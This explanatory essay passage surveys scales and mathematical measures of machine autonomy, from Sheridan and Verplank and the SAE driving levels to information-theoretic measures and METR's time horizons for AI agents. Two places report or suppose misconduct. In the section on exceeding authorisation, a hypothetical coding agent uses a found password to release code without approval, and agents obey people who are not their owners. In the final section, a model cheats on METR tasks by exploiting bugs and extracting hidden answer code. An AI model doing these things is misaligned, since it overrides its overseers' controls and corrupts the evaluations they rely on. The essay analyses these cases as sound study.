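Levels 2 to 4 concern who chooses, levels 5 and 6 concern consent, and levels 7 to 9 concern reporting. Machines at levels 7 and 9 may do the same work and differ only in what they report to the human. The list forms a single order as long as a machine stops asking for consent before it stops reporting. A bank's fraud detector could break that pattern if it needed a clerk's approval to freeze an account, as at level 5, but told her what happened next only if she asked, as at level 8.

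Many later writers know the list from *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000). That version places a computer that suggests a single option at level 4, up from level 3 in 1978. The larger change was to rate four functions separately: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and carrying out the action. A hospital monitor that tracks a patient's pulse and sounds an alarm is highly automated in the first two functions and hardly at all in the others. A pump that delivers whatever dose a nurse has entered is automated only in carrying out the action.

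Neither device is more automated overall unless someone weights the functions. If the four ratings varied independently and never tied, most pairs of systems would have no clear order, because one system would exceed the other on all four functions in only one pair out of eight (2 × ½ × ½ × ½ × ½). Real ratings are probably correlated to some extent, so more pairs would have a clear order.

Parasuraman and colleagues wanted to help designers decide which functions to automate and how far. They stressed that automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it. A pilot who no longer flies by hand has to monitor the autopilot, and she may lose the flying skill she needs if it fails.

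*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) used a simulated control task to test whether intermediate levels of automation could keep operators involved. Under normal conditions, people did best when the computer carried out the actions. When the automation failed, operators who had not been carrying out the actions recovered less well. Performance was worse when the human and the computer generated options together than when either did so alone. An intermediate level of automation therefore doesn't always produce intermediate performance, and designers can't choose the best level from the scale alone.

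Laboratory results of this kind may not carry over to real workplaces. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study operators of complex systems, agree with another critic that models based on human information processing may describe such operators poorly. They write of a "frustrating discrepancy" between the models' predictions and what researchers observe in practice.

### Cars and unmanned vehicles

The best-known level scale is SAE International's standard J3016 for driving automation. At Level 0, the driver does all the sustained driving. At Level 1, the system either steers or controls the speed, and at Level 2 it does both while the driver supervises. At Level 3, the system does all the driving under certain conditions, but a person must be ready to take over when it asks. At Level 4, the system is still limited to certain conditions, but it can bring the car to safety without a person taking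 over. At Level 5, the system no longer has that limit and can drive wherever an ordinary driver could.

The step from Level 2 to Level 3 changes who watches the road, the step from 3 to 4 changes who deals with a failure, and the step from 4 to 5 changes where the system works. A slow shuttle on a closed campus can be at Level 4 while a car that handles motorway traffic very well is at Level 2, because the car's driver still has to supervise.

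SAE International avoids the word "autonomous" partly because driving systems do not govern themselves. Its meaning has also become unclear. Roboticists first used it for systems with the ability and authority to make decisions independently and self-sufficiently, but people then stretched it until it meant little more than "automated", and disagreed about whether it covered only Level 5 or also lower levels. Calling a car autonomous also obscures whether it depends on outside help. If a car needs data from other vehicles or roadside equipment to drive safely, SAE International would rather call it cooperative. This last reason applies equally to AI agents, many of which cannot work without a model running on another company's computers.

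In the 2000s, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology led work on a broader framework, Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS), for robots on land, in the air and at sea. It rates a system on three axes: the complexity of its mission, the difficulty of its environment, and its independence from human operators. A summary scale runs from 0, for remote control, to 10, for a robot that carries out the most complex missions in the hardest environments with almost no human involvement.

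The first two axes prevent a simple machine from reaching a high level just because it needs no help. If human independence were the only axis, a cart that follows a painted line through a warehouse for months without an operator would rank far above a robot that searches collapsed buildings and asks for help every few minutes.

The axes also affect one another. If the search robot moved from rubble to an empty car park, it would need help less often, so its independence would rise even though the robot itself had not changed. An ALFUS rating therefore describes a robot on a particular mission in a particular place. This resembles Anthropic's view that autonomy is a characteristic of a deployment.

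### From driving to AI agents

Several recent scales for AI agents copy the form of the driving levels. *Data Agents* (2026) adapts SAE International's six levels to systems that manage and analyse data. Levels 1 to 4 mostly describe a shrinking human role, until the agent needs neither supervision nor explicit instructions. At Level 5, however, the agent should invent new methods. This is a different property, because a closely supervised agent could have an original idea and an unsupervised one could use only textbook methods.

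Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, whose levels Lassiter and Bent reproduce, also adapted the driving scale. Their levels progress from a single automated task to a range of tasks, then most tasks, then all tasks in certain circumstances, and finally all tasks without oversight. An agent's level can depend on how one counts tasks. If an agent writes code and a person reviews it, the agent does one of two tasks. If the writing is split into planning, coding, testing and documenting, the same agent does four of five.

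In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind defined levels of autonomy by the role the AI plays for its user. They expected higher levels to become possible as systems become more capable, and they linked each level to a risk. For example, people may lose their own skills by relying on a writing tool at level 1, and systems at level 4 could displace workers on a large scale.

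Feng and colleagues instead named their levels after the user's role. The table shows both scales alongside the two that Zheng and colleagues use at ExxonMobil.

| Level | Morris and colleagues: role of the AI | Feng and colleagues: role of the user | Zheng and colleagues: capability | Zheng and colleagues: permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tool | Operator | Model or tool | Does a small task when a person calls it |
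| 2 | Consultant | Collaborator | Adviser | Recommends, while people act |
| 3 | Collaborator | Consultant | Junior operator | Acts under supervision |
| 4 | Expert | Approver | Senior operator | Pursues a goal within set limits |
| 5 | Agent | Observer | Plant manager | Makes decisions within set policies |

The word "consultant" appears at level 2 in one column and level 3 in the next because the AI gives the advice in the first and the user gives it in the second. Levels 3 and 4 on Feng and colleagues' scale differ fairly subtly. When writing up its research, a level 3 agent would ask the user what sort of report she needs, while a level 4 agent would choose a format itself and ask only for her approval. A level 5 agent would ask nothing, and she could control it only by switching it off.

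Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, proposes a scale from L0 to L5 that depends partly on whether a machine can detect when it should stop. A factory arm that repeats fixed movements is at L0, and a grammar checker that suggests corrections is at L1. A robotic vacuum cleaner that cleans a room by itself but needs help with new obstacles is at L2. At L3, a machine can decide when to hand control back. Mirsky's example is a surgical robot that can stitch a wound but calls the surgeon if there is unexpected bleeding. An L4 machine works continuously within constraints and lets a person override it, and an L5 machine needs no oversight under any conditions.

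A machine can get stuck without recognising that it should hand over. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) placed the agents it studied at L2, although they could send email, manage files and run commands. They could not reliably tell when a task was beyond them or when they should defer to their owners. On this scale they rank level with the vacuum cleaner and below a robot that can only stitch.

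Other scales are based on an agent's software or on the work it does. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) raises an agent's level as users give it less input and developers write less of the code that controls it. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) grades human intervention in research from 0 to 5, and warns that its levels do not measure intelligence or scientific merit. At level 3, a system chooses and runs experiments within a question people have set. At level 4 it also formulates subsidiary questions within a broad field, and at level 5 it identifies important problems itself. In Bailyn's terms, the levels up to 3 add operational autonomy and the last two add strategic autonomy. The order of the levels implies that machines will gain freedom over method before freedom over the problem. Some of Bailyn's industrial recruits did not gain them in that order.

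### One coding agent on each scale

The differences are easier to see with a single agent. Suppose an online shop's payment page rejects some valid postcodes, and an engineer tells a coding agent to fix it. The agent searches the code, finds the fault, writes and tests a correction on a separate copy, and asks the engineer to approve the change before it goes into the live site. It works for an hour without contact with the engineer and lists everything it did. It fixes common faults well, but when a problem is too hard it sometimes keeps trying instead of asking for help.

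| Scale | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sheridan and Verplank | 7 for the work on the copy, 5 for the live site | It reports its edits afterwards but needs approval to release them |
| Parasuraman and colleagues | High for information, analysis and choice of solution; low for action on the live site | A person controls only the final action |
| ALFUS | Fairly high independence, moderate mission, easy environment | The task is limited and the code is orderly |
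| Morris and colleagues | 2 or 4 | It acts only when called, but then does most of the work |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | 3 | It does most tasks but not the critical decision |
| Feng and colleagues | 4 | The engineer is an approver |
| Mirsky | L2 | It does not reliably know when to hand over |
| Zheng and colleagues, capability | 4 | It plans and completes work from a goal |
| Zheng and colleagues, permission | 3 | A person approves the consequential step |

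Another grader might judge some of these differently. The driving levels are absent because they apply only to vehicles, and a strict grader would leave out ALFUS for the same reason.

No conversion that preserves order, like the one between Celsius and Fahrenheit, can translate between Feng and colleagues' scale and Mirsky's, because the two scales rank some agents in opposite orders. For example, a grant-writing agent that regularly asks its user what she wants to emphasise, and hands the work back when it reaches a question it can't answer, would be at level 3 on Feng and colleagues' scale and L3 on Mirsky's. The coding agent is at level 4 on the first scale and L2 on the second, which puts it above the writing agent on one and below it on the other.

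The scales respond differently to small changes in the coding agent. If the company let it release its own corrections, its permission level would rise from 3 to 4 and its level for the live site on Sheridan and Verplank's list from 5 to 7. Its capability and its place on Mirsky's scale would stay the same. If instead a new model learned to recognise hard problems, the agent could move up to L3. But the same improvement might lower it from level 4 to level 3 on the scale of Feng and colleagues if it began to consult the engineer about ambiguous requests.

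Grading can also be difficult within a single scale. Feng and colleagues define autonomy as a matter of design but propose finding an agent's level by testing its performance. The agent first works alone, and if its success rate reaches a threshold *T*, it is at level 5. Otherwise a user gives it approvals, then advice, and so on, until its success rate reaches *T*. Suppose an agent completes 60 per cent of tasks alone, 75 per cent with approvals and 90 per cent with advice. It is at level 5 if *T* is 50 per cent, level 4 if *T* is 70 per cent and level 3 if *T* is 85 per cent. The test measures how much help the agent needs, which is useful for judging capability. But a capable agent designed to ask permission for everything might fail when working alone because nobody answered, and its result would then reflect its design.

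Zheng and colleagues found that a system's level depends on what is counted as part of it. Their data-engineering agent consists of several smaller agents, each at capability level 3, under a supervisor that combines their work. They rate the whole system at level 4 because it can find gaps in the data, work out the cause and repair them.

### Why the Pentagon's advisers wanted to drop levels

Some critics doubt that a machine has a level of autonomy at all. *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), a Defense Science Board report to the US Department of Defense, argued that levels draw attention to the computer when designers should be thinking about how people and computers work together. In a briefing on the report, the board advised the department to stop trying to define levels of autonomy.

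The board defined autonomy as a capability that makes a particular action automatic or, "within specified boundaries", self-governing. *DoD Autonomy Roadmap* (Bornstein, 2015) repeats this definition. On this view, autonomy describes a drone's particular actions rather than the drone as a whole. A drone may fly to a location by itself, after which a pilot takes control to look at a building and an analyst elsewhere decides what to photograph. Its level of autonomy would change several times during one flight, and an average would not describe any of the phases. The board proposed asking instead who controls what at each rank of command, how this changes during a mission, and what designers give up by choosing one arrangement over another.

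Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013) start from that report in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*. One of the myths they list is that autonomy has a single dimension. They argue that autonomy combines self-sufficiency, the ability to manage without help, with self-directedness, freedom from outside control. A planetary rover may be able to cross rocky ground unaided but go only where scientists send it, while a toy robot let loose in a room has nobody directing it but is helpless once it falls over. Self-sufficiency is close to capability, and self-directedness is close to authorisation.

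The idea that autonomy comes in clearly separated levels is another of the myths. The tasks in a job are connected, so when a machine takes over one, people have to do the others differently. An engineer who hands coding to an agent has to judge the code it writes, and if she approves everything without reading it, the agent has far more influence than one would expect from its level. Feng and colleagues recognise this danger and ask how designers could prevent it.

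Workplace evidence supports the part of the criticism about partnership. Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026), in *From Tool to Agent*, interviewed 16 people who used AI systems in healthcare, finance and management. Radiologists and other doctors made the final decision and were accountable for it. In banks, a system approved or refused loans, but loan officers were still accountable for its decisions and had to explain them to customers. A manager, rather than the loan officer, may have chosen how much the system would decide. A level based on the relationship between an AI and its user would leave out that manager and the customer who was refused a loan. With only 16 interviews, the study can't show how common this problem is.

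### Why designers and regulators keep using them

Levels can still be useful for making rules. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) cites the driving standard as evidence that a scale can anchor regulation and industry practice where safety is at stake. It uses the levels of Feng and colleagues to help sort a company's agents by risk and requires stricter controls at higher levels. The levels only need to be in order for this purpose, since a company can require a second reviewer for every agent at level 4 or above.

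Zheng and colleagues keep their list short because lawyers, risk managers and engineers all have to apply it, and they may ignore or misuse a scheme they find too complicated. Reviewers at ExxonMobil can also change an agent's permission without reassessing its capability. Another of the company's agents answers engineers' questions about oil and gas fields, where staff review around 20,000 field reports a year. It has capability level 3 but permission level 2, so it may only give advice. Equipment of the wrong size can't easily be replaced once it is down a well, and the reviewers had no independent way to check the agent's answers.

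Feng and colleagues suggest that an outside body could issue certificates stating the highest level at which an agent may operate. The developer would have to show that the agent behaves at that level "and no higher", and renew the certificate if the agent got new tools or moved to a new environment. By requiring renewal, Feng and colleagues concede much of the critics' point, since the certificate would apply to one agent in one setting.

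Newer schemes no longer give a machine a single level. In *The Digital Apprentice* (2026), an agent has a separate level for each skill, as a trainee doctor has for each activity. It moves up a level in a skill only if there is evidence of its competence and a person authorises the promotion, but it moves down automatically if its work gets worse. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) keeps one scale for how people oversee an agent and adds another for how far its actions reach. The second scale also covers whether an action can be undone, because a deleted database is equally hard to recover whether or not someone approved the deletion.

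Levels are easiest to defend as rules about who does what in a given task. The critics seem right that a level describes a machine poorly. A regulator who knew only that the coding agent was at "level 4" would not know whether it was very able, loosely supervised or both. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* argues that researchers should describe progress with one framework instead of several overlapping ones. That would reduce confusion within a field such as automated science, but to use the same levels across fields, graders would first have to agree on the property they were grading.

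### Agents that exceed their authorisation

Levels of permission assume that an agent stays within its permission. Suppose the coding agent finds the engineer's password in a log and uses it to put its correction on the live site. Whether this makes it more autonomous depends on which property is measured. Its authorisation is the same, and the company will probably reduce it. Its capability is also the same, although the incident may reveal an ability that testers had missed. Its exercised independence is greater, because it took a step without the required approval. A technician who rewrites a marking script when she is only allowed to follow a checklist has also acted more independently, but her job gives her no more discretion than before.

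Under some definitions, the agent would count as more autonomous. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) quotes an international standard, ISO/IEC 22989, in which an autonomous system can change its "intended domain of use or goal" without outside intervention or oversight. An agent that extended its own work from a test copy to a live site would at least partly fit this description, unless it waited for approval. Under Feng and colleagues' definition, the agent would stay at level 4 even if it did not wait, because its designers intended the engineer to approve the change. But skipping approval would violate a level 4 certificate, which limits how the agent behaves.

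Breaking a rule is also weak evidence of whose aims an agent is pursuing. The coding agent was still trying to fix the postcode fault, as the engineer had asked. Mirsky describes a warehouse robot that breaks through its fence to carry explosives away from a fire. It disobeys a constraint to serve its standing mission, just as a guide dog refuses to lead its owner into traffic. Mirsky wants an agent to compare a command with its standing goals, work out what the person is trying to achieve, and look for alternatives before it overrides anyone. Only at L5, where no instructions or constraints are left to override, would disobedience mean rejecting the mission itself. That case comes closest to a question of personal autonomy, though we would still need to ask where the agent's new aim came from.

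Some breaches involve no independent judgement. Mirsky notes that even an L0 machine may look rebellious when it misreads an instruction. In 2026, researchers and companies reported several incidents in which agents exceeded their authority. Some of the agents that Shapira and colleagues studied did so by obeying people who were not their owners, which took them out of their owners' control without making them more self-directed.

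An evaluator who counts the actions an agent takes without approval should therefore record forbidden actions separately. Otherwise the coding agent that used the password would score higher than an identical agent that could have used it but waited for the engineer.

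## Mathematical measures that apply to any system

Most level scales describe what is left for an operator or user to do, so they are hard to apply to a person who works without one. Mathematicians and researchers in artificial life, a field that simulates lifelike behaviour on computers, have looked for measures that don't need an operator or user. These measures require only a system whose state changes over time and surroundings that may influence it, so they apply to a doctoral student, a coding agent and even a thermostat.

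### Uncertainty in bits

The measures come from information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in 1948 to analyse communication. Its basic quantity is entropy, the uncertainty about an outcome:

H = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

Here *p* is the probability of each possible outcome, and the sum runs over all of them. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits, and a coin with two heads has none.

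Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one thing reduces our uncertainty about another. If a friend watches a fair coin land and truthfully reports the result, her report gives us 1 bit about the coin. If she only guesses, it gives us 0 bits. *Conditional* mutual information is the reduction when we already know some third thing. For example, if we have already seen the coin ourselves, her truthful report gives us 0 bits.

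### How far a system fixes its own next state

Bertschinger, Olbrich and colleagues (2008), in *Autonomy*, made what they called a tentative proposal for measuring autonomy with these quantities. They asked how much a system's present state reveals about its next state when we already know what the environment has done:

conditional measure = H(next state, given environment) − H(next state, given environment and present state)

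A system can score zero in two ways. If the environment determines what the system will do, the first term is zero. If the system behaves at random, knowing its present state doesn't help predict what it will do, so the two terms are equal. A system scores high only if its own state determines behaviour that the environment leaves open.

Four small systems show how this works. Each has a single state, 0 or 1, and its environment supplies a new fair coin toss (also 0 or 1) at every step. The last column gives a simpler measure, the mutual information between the present and next states when we ignore the environment.

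| System | H given environment | H given environment and present state | Conditional measure | Simple measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copier: takes the value of the latest toss | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Flipper: tosses a fair coin of its own | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Clock: starts at random, then alternates | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Adder: starts at random, keeps its state if the toss is 0 and switches if it is 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

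A score of zero seems right for the copier and the flipper, since the copier only follows its surroundings and the flipper follows nothing. The adder is harder to judge because its present state and the toss together determine what it does next, but neither alone helps predict it. Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2014), in *The Information Theory of Individuality*, use the same kind of case to explain why the two measures can disagree. The conditional measure assigns the whole bit to the system, while the simple one assigns it none.

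Bertschinger and colleagues recommend the simple measure when a system fully controls its environment. Suppose the clock switches a lamp on and off, and we count the lamp as the environment. The lamp has no influence on the clock, but anyone who sees the lamp can work out the clock's next state, so the conditional measure falls from 1 to 0 while the simple measure stays at 1.

When a system and its environment influence each other, observation alone may not show which of them produced a pattern. Bertschinger and colleagues therefore define a causal version of the measure for systems whose interactions are known, based on what would happen if someone intervened. If we switched the lamp by hand, the clock would keep alternating, so the causal version again assigns the clock one bit of autonomy. They concede that cases like the adder remain a problem, because neither the system nor the environment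 causes the result alone.

### Prediction from a system's own past

The neuroscientist Anil Seth proposed a measure that is easier to apply to ordinary data. In *Measuring autonomy and emergence via Granger causality*, Seth (2010) asks whether a variable's own past improves a forecast of its future beyond what outside variables already provide. He uses a statistical method named after the economist Clive Granger, which compares the errors of two forecasts:

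G-autonomy = ln(error variance without the variable's own past / error variance with it)

Suppose we use a researcher's teaching load and deadlines to forecast how many hours she will spend on a project each week, and the forecast errors have a variance of 4. When we also use her hours from earlier weeks, the variance falls to 1. Her score is the natural log of the ratio of the two variances, ln(4/1), or about 1.39. If her earlier hours had not improved the forecast, the ratio would have been 1 and her score 0.

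This measure is closely related to the previous one. Barnett, Barrett and Seth show in *Granger causality and transfer entropy are equivalent for Gaussian variables* that forecasting and information measures of causal influence are equivalent for variables that follow bell curves. Under the same assumption, the researcher's score corresponds to ½ log₂ 4, or 1 bit, of conditional mutual information. In work on groups of variables, Barrett, Barnett and Seth (2010) also argued for reformulating the autonomy measure.

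The equivalence breaks down for the one-bit systems. The usual forecasts add up a separate contribution from each variable, so they can't capture the adder's rule, and its score falls from 1 bit to 0. The clock's own past removes all error from the forecast, so its score has no upper limit. Seth tested the measure in a simulation of predators and prey, and measured autonomy rose as the animals adapted through evolution. This is encouraging if we expect better-adapted animals to be more autonomous, but it doesn't show that the measure would rank people sensibly.

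### Empowerment

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, measure the control an agent could have. An agent's empowerment is the largest amount of information that its actions can carry to its own later sensor readings:

empowerment = maximum of I(sequence of actions; later sensor reading)

The maximum covers every way of choosing the actions, so it does not depend on the agent's habits. When each action always has the same result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of results the agent can tell apart. A driver at a junction with roads to four different towns has 2 bits of empowerment. If two of the roads lead to the same town, she has log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits.

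In their first experiment, Klyubin and colleagues simulated an agent on a large grid with a signal source at the centre. At each step, the agent could stay put or move one cell. Its sensor compared the signal at up to 20 points around it and registered which point had the strongest signal. The researchers used simulated evolution to find the arrangement of points that gave the most empowerment over four steps. An agent that started at the source reached 4.32 bits, the maximum for a sensor with 20 possible readings. One that started 20 cells away along both axes reached 2.81 bits, equivalent to 7 distinguishable results.

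They then gave the agent a fixed sensor with 16 readings and let its movements evolve instead. Its empowerment reached 4 bits near the source but 2.81 bits farther away, because it could not travel far enough in four steps to change the signal's direction much. When they allowed longer jumps, it reached 4 bits from all six starting places they tried. Empowerment therefore applies to an agent in a particular place, much as an ALFUS rating applies to a robot on a particular mission.

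Klyubin and colleagues stress that empowerment concerns what an agent can do, not what it does, so it is closer to capability than to exercised independence. Including only permitted actions would adapt it to measure authorisation. If an agent has eight commands with eight distinguishable results but may use only two of them, the figure falls from 3 bits to 1.

The definition leaves out effects that the agent never perceives. An adviser whose recommendations change a company has no empowerment over it if the adviser never learns what happened to the recommendations. Klyubin and colleagues accept this consequence because they want a measure that needs no outside view of the world. Their example is a person who can make a particular neuron in her brain fire but would never know it.

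Empowerment counts results regardless of their importance, which is a larger problem for measuring personal autonomy. A choice among two hundred breakfast cereals counts as about 7.6 bits, while a choice between two professions counts as 1 bit. Raz's point about counting options applies here too.

### Evolved automata

In *Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata*, Albantakis (2021) compared many such measures on small simulated agents. Each had a network of on-off units, with up to five sensors, four internal units and three units that controlled movement. She evolved them to follow a path on which symbols showed where to turn left or right. In the easiest task, the symbols always had the same meaning. In the other two, the meanings varied at random between trials, so an agent generally had to work out what the symbols meant and remember it.

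Albantakis ran 50 separate evolutions for each task. All 50 automata completed the paths in the easiest task, 31 did so in the task with two changing symbols, and 16 in the task with four. For these 97, she calculated a version of the conditional measure that used the last four sensor readings as the environment. The scores were close to 0 bits in the easiest task and about 1 bit in the other two, and they varied very little between automata doing the same task. The measure therefore seemed to reflect what the task required more than how any particular automaton worked.

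The causal version gave a different result. Albantakis calculated it by considering what each network would do if someone set its units to every possible combination of states. Its correlation with the observational version was 0.70, but it varied considerably within each task. Another measure, the share of an automaton's movements caused by its internal units, did not correlate with any other measure of autonomy.

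Albantakis also used integrated information, or Φ, a measure from a theory of consciousness. Φ measures how much a system's parts constrain one another as a whole, and it is zero in a network whose units have no feedback loops between them. Automata with and without such loops completed the paths in all three tasks. Albantakis concludes that two systems can behave the same way and still differ widely in autonomy. That follows if the causal measures are right, but someone who thinks autonomy shows in behaviour could take the result as a reason to reject Φ.

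The experiment also raises the question of whether memory counts as autonomy. Albantakis thinks the extra bit in the harder tasks was probably the code that the automaton had learned from its surroundings. The bit might have disappeared if she had counted enough earlier sensor readings as part of the environment. A technician who reads each step from a checklist on the wall resembles the copier, but one who memorized the list last year scores higher because her next step depends on her own state. Her score falls again if we count last year's instructions as part of the environment, although her work is the same.

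Bertschinger (2009), in a short report on the 2008 proposal, likewise found a close relationship between autonomy and memory in simple systems. Albantakis argues that researchers may sometimes want to discount memory but should not exclude it, because memory frees a system from reacting only to what is happening now. This seems right for the technician too. Memorizing the list makes her less dependent on the copy on the wall, though it gives her no more say over what the list contains.

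### The clock's high score

The clock only alternates between two states, yet it scores 1 bit, the maximum for a one-bit system. A dial that steps through twelve positions from a random start would score about 3.6 bits. A switch that never moves also scores 1 bit if its starting position was random, because its present state determines its next one.

The clock's score of one bit also depends on our not knowing how it started. If we knew that it began at 0 and how many steps had passed, learning its present state would remove no uncertainty, and the clock would score 0.

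People can score well for similarly poor reasons. If the carpenter who drinks against his own resolutions does so every evening whatever happens around him, his past predicts his behaviour, and knowing his surroundings adds little to the prediction. A scientist who repeats the same experiment regardless of the results could score higher than a colleague who uses the results to decide what to do next. The measure detects independence from the environment but cannot distinguish self-government from compulsion or stubbornness.

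Krakauer and colleagues, who want to identify living individuals, offer a partial reply. They also require robustness, meaning mechanisms that detect and correct disturbances. The alternating clock, if pushed one step ahead, stays one step ahead, whereas an animal that gets too hot acts to cool itself. Albantakis cites further conditions from the philosopher Margaret Boden, namely that a system generated its own internal mechanisms and can change them from within, and the clock meets neither. But these conditions are additions to the measures, and someone would still have to quantify and weight them.

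### Where the system ends

Every measure so far requires us to know what belongs to the system. The copier and the coin it copies each score 0 on their own, but as one system they score 1 bit, because the coin's present face determines the copier's next state. Krakauer and colleagues prove that widening the system's boundary never lowers the conditional or simple measure, so a university would score at least as high as any of its researchers.

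They turn this into a method for finding a system's boundary. One starts with a small group of variables, adds others, and checks whether autonomy rises and whether the remaining environment adds less to the forecast. Including an animal's metabolism should improve a forecast of its behaviour, while including a second animal's limbs probably won't. Using both checks works better than using the first alone. For example, adding an unrelated wall clock to a researcher would raise total autonomy, but the second check would exclude the clock because her surroundings would influence her as much as before.

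The method would still group the copier with its coin, and it might group an obedient employee with the manager whose orders she follows for the same reason. Krakauer and colleagues might not consider this a mistake, since they expect to find individuals at several levels, including societies. Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2020) later distinguished organismal, colonial and driven forms of individuality, which depend on the environment to different degrees. Looking for individuals at several levels is reasonable in biology, but an employer who wants to know how autonomous the employee is has already decided on the boundary between her and her surroundings.

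Searching every boundary also quickly becomes impractical. *A coarse-graining account of individuality* shows that *n* variables can be divided into a system and an environment in 2*ⁿ* − 2 ways, which is 1,022 for ten variables and more than a thousand trillion for fifty. *Information dynamics and the emergence of high-order individuality in ecosystems* applies the idea to models of species populations, and warns that the boundary it finds in the data should not be confused with the natural environment.

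### How finely to describe a state

A British traffic light cycles through red, red with amber, green, and amber. Suppose each phase lasts one step, the light starts at a random phase, and nothing outside affects it. If we record all its lamps, it has four equally likely states, each of which determines the next, so it scores 2 bits. If we record only the amber lamp, it alternates between off and on, so the score is 1 bit. If we record only the red lamp, it is on for two steps and then off for two. Whether it is on or off now, it has an even chance of being on at the next step, so the score is 0.

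The length of a time step matters, and Krakauer and colleagues acknowledge that regularities may vanish over very short or very long periods. They hope the method itself will identify the best variables and time scales, because some will reveal more coordinated behaviour than others. Even if it does, the best description of a person may use hourly steps, while the best description of an AI agent may use one-second steps. Their scores in bits per step would then not be comparable without a further argument.

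### Estimating the score of a researcher at work

Albantakis could calculate her measures because each automaton had at most twelve on-off units, and therefore at most 4,096 possible states. A researcher is far more complicated. Describing her with only 20 yes-or-no facts, such as whether she is reading or whether she trusts her latest result, and her surroundings with another 10 would give 2³⁰, or about a billion, combinations. With one observation per hour and 2,000 working hours a year, it would take more than 500,000 years to see each combination once.

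A shorter record can produce almost meaningless figures. Suppose the researcher is never in exactly the same state twice in 1,000 observations. Each state then seems to predict the next one perfectly, and the simple measure, calculated directly from the record, is log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. If her surroundings never repeat either, they also seem to predict her next state perfectly, and the conditional measure is 0. Both results come from the shortage of data, so we can't learn anything about her from them.

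Seth's measure needs much less data, because a forecast that adds up the effects of 30 variables requires estimating only about 30 quantities. But it can miss combined effects like the adder's, which are probably common in research. For example, whether a scientist repeats an experiment may depend on her result and her current hypothesis together.

Causal measures are even more demanding, because someone must set the system to chosen states and observe what follows. Engineers can restart a copy of an AI agent from the same point many times, though they could try only a tiny fraction of its possible states. Nobody can return a person to an earlier state and change one belief. Nobody has yet shown how to obtain comparable figures in bits for people and machines.

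## Measuring how independently AI agents work

Nobody has the records needed to score a working researcher or agent in bits. Organisations that follow AI agents record simpler things, such as whether an agent finishes a task, how long it runs before it stops, and how closely a person directs it. Their figures from tests in which nobody helps the agent measure its capability, while those from ordinary use measure how independently it works in practice.

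### Time horizons

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures an agent by the length of the tasks it can complete, where length is the time a skilled person takes to do the task. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced this measure, called the time horizon. METR's researchers timed people with relevant expertise on two existing collections of tasks and 66 new, shorter tasks, and gave the same tasks to AI models. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, each model attempted each task about eight times.

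METR then fits a logistic curve, which relates the model's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. One way to write it is:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵇ)

Here *t* is the time the task takes a person, *h* is the model's 50 per cent time horizon, and *b* is how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, that chance is one half.

Suppose an agent completes 80 per cent of the tasks that take a person 15 minutes, 50 per cent of those that take an hour and 20 per cent of those that take four hours. A curve with *h* = 60 minutes and *b* = 1 fits these results exactly. The agent's 50 per cent horizon is one hour, but its 80 per cent horizon is 15 minutes. A company that needs dependable work would care more about the 80 per cent horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page METR updates as it tests new models, gives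 both horizons.

Doubling an agent's horizon does not make it twice as capable in any obvious sense. If the horizon in the example doubled to two hours, the agent's success rate would rise from 50 to 67 per cent on one-hour tasks and from 94 to 97 per cent on four-minute tasks.

The 2025 paper estimated that OpenAI's model o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes, and that the horizons of the best models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR (2026) introduced a new set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.1, and re-estimated 14 models. On these tasks, GPT-4, from March 2023, had a horizon of 3.5 minutes, GPT-5, from August 2025, 214 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5, 320 minutes. The doubling time since 2024 was 89 days. METR corrected its method in March, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February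 2026, has a horizon of about 12 hours.

### Tasks that are too short

For the next model, Claude Mythos Preview, METR gave only a lower limit of 16 hours, and it considers any higher estimate unreliable with the Time Horizon 1.1 tasks. To find where an agent's success rate falls to one half, testers need enough tasks that it fails, but the best models now complete most of the long ones.

The estimate becomes so unstable that one extra success can double it. If the longest tasks in a test take people 16 hours and *b* is again 1, an agent that completes seven out of ten of these tasks has an estimated horizon of about 37 hours. Completing eight would give 64 hours, and nine would give 144. All three estimates are longer than any task in the test.

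Cheating can also make results hard to interpret. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model sometimes exploited bugs in the test environment or used strategies that the task ruled out. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software, and the estimated horizon depended heavily on how METR treated these attempts. If an agent solves five of ten tasks honestly, cheats on three and fails the other two, its success rate is 50 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 80 per cent if it counts as success, and 71 per cent if the tester drops the three tasks on which it cheated.

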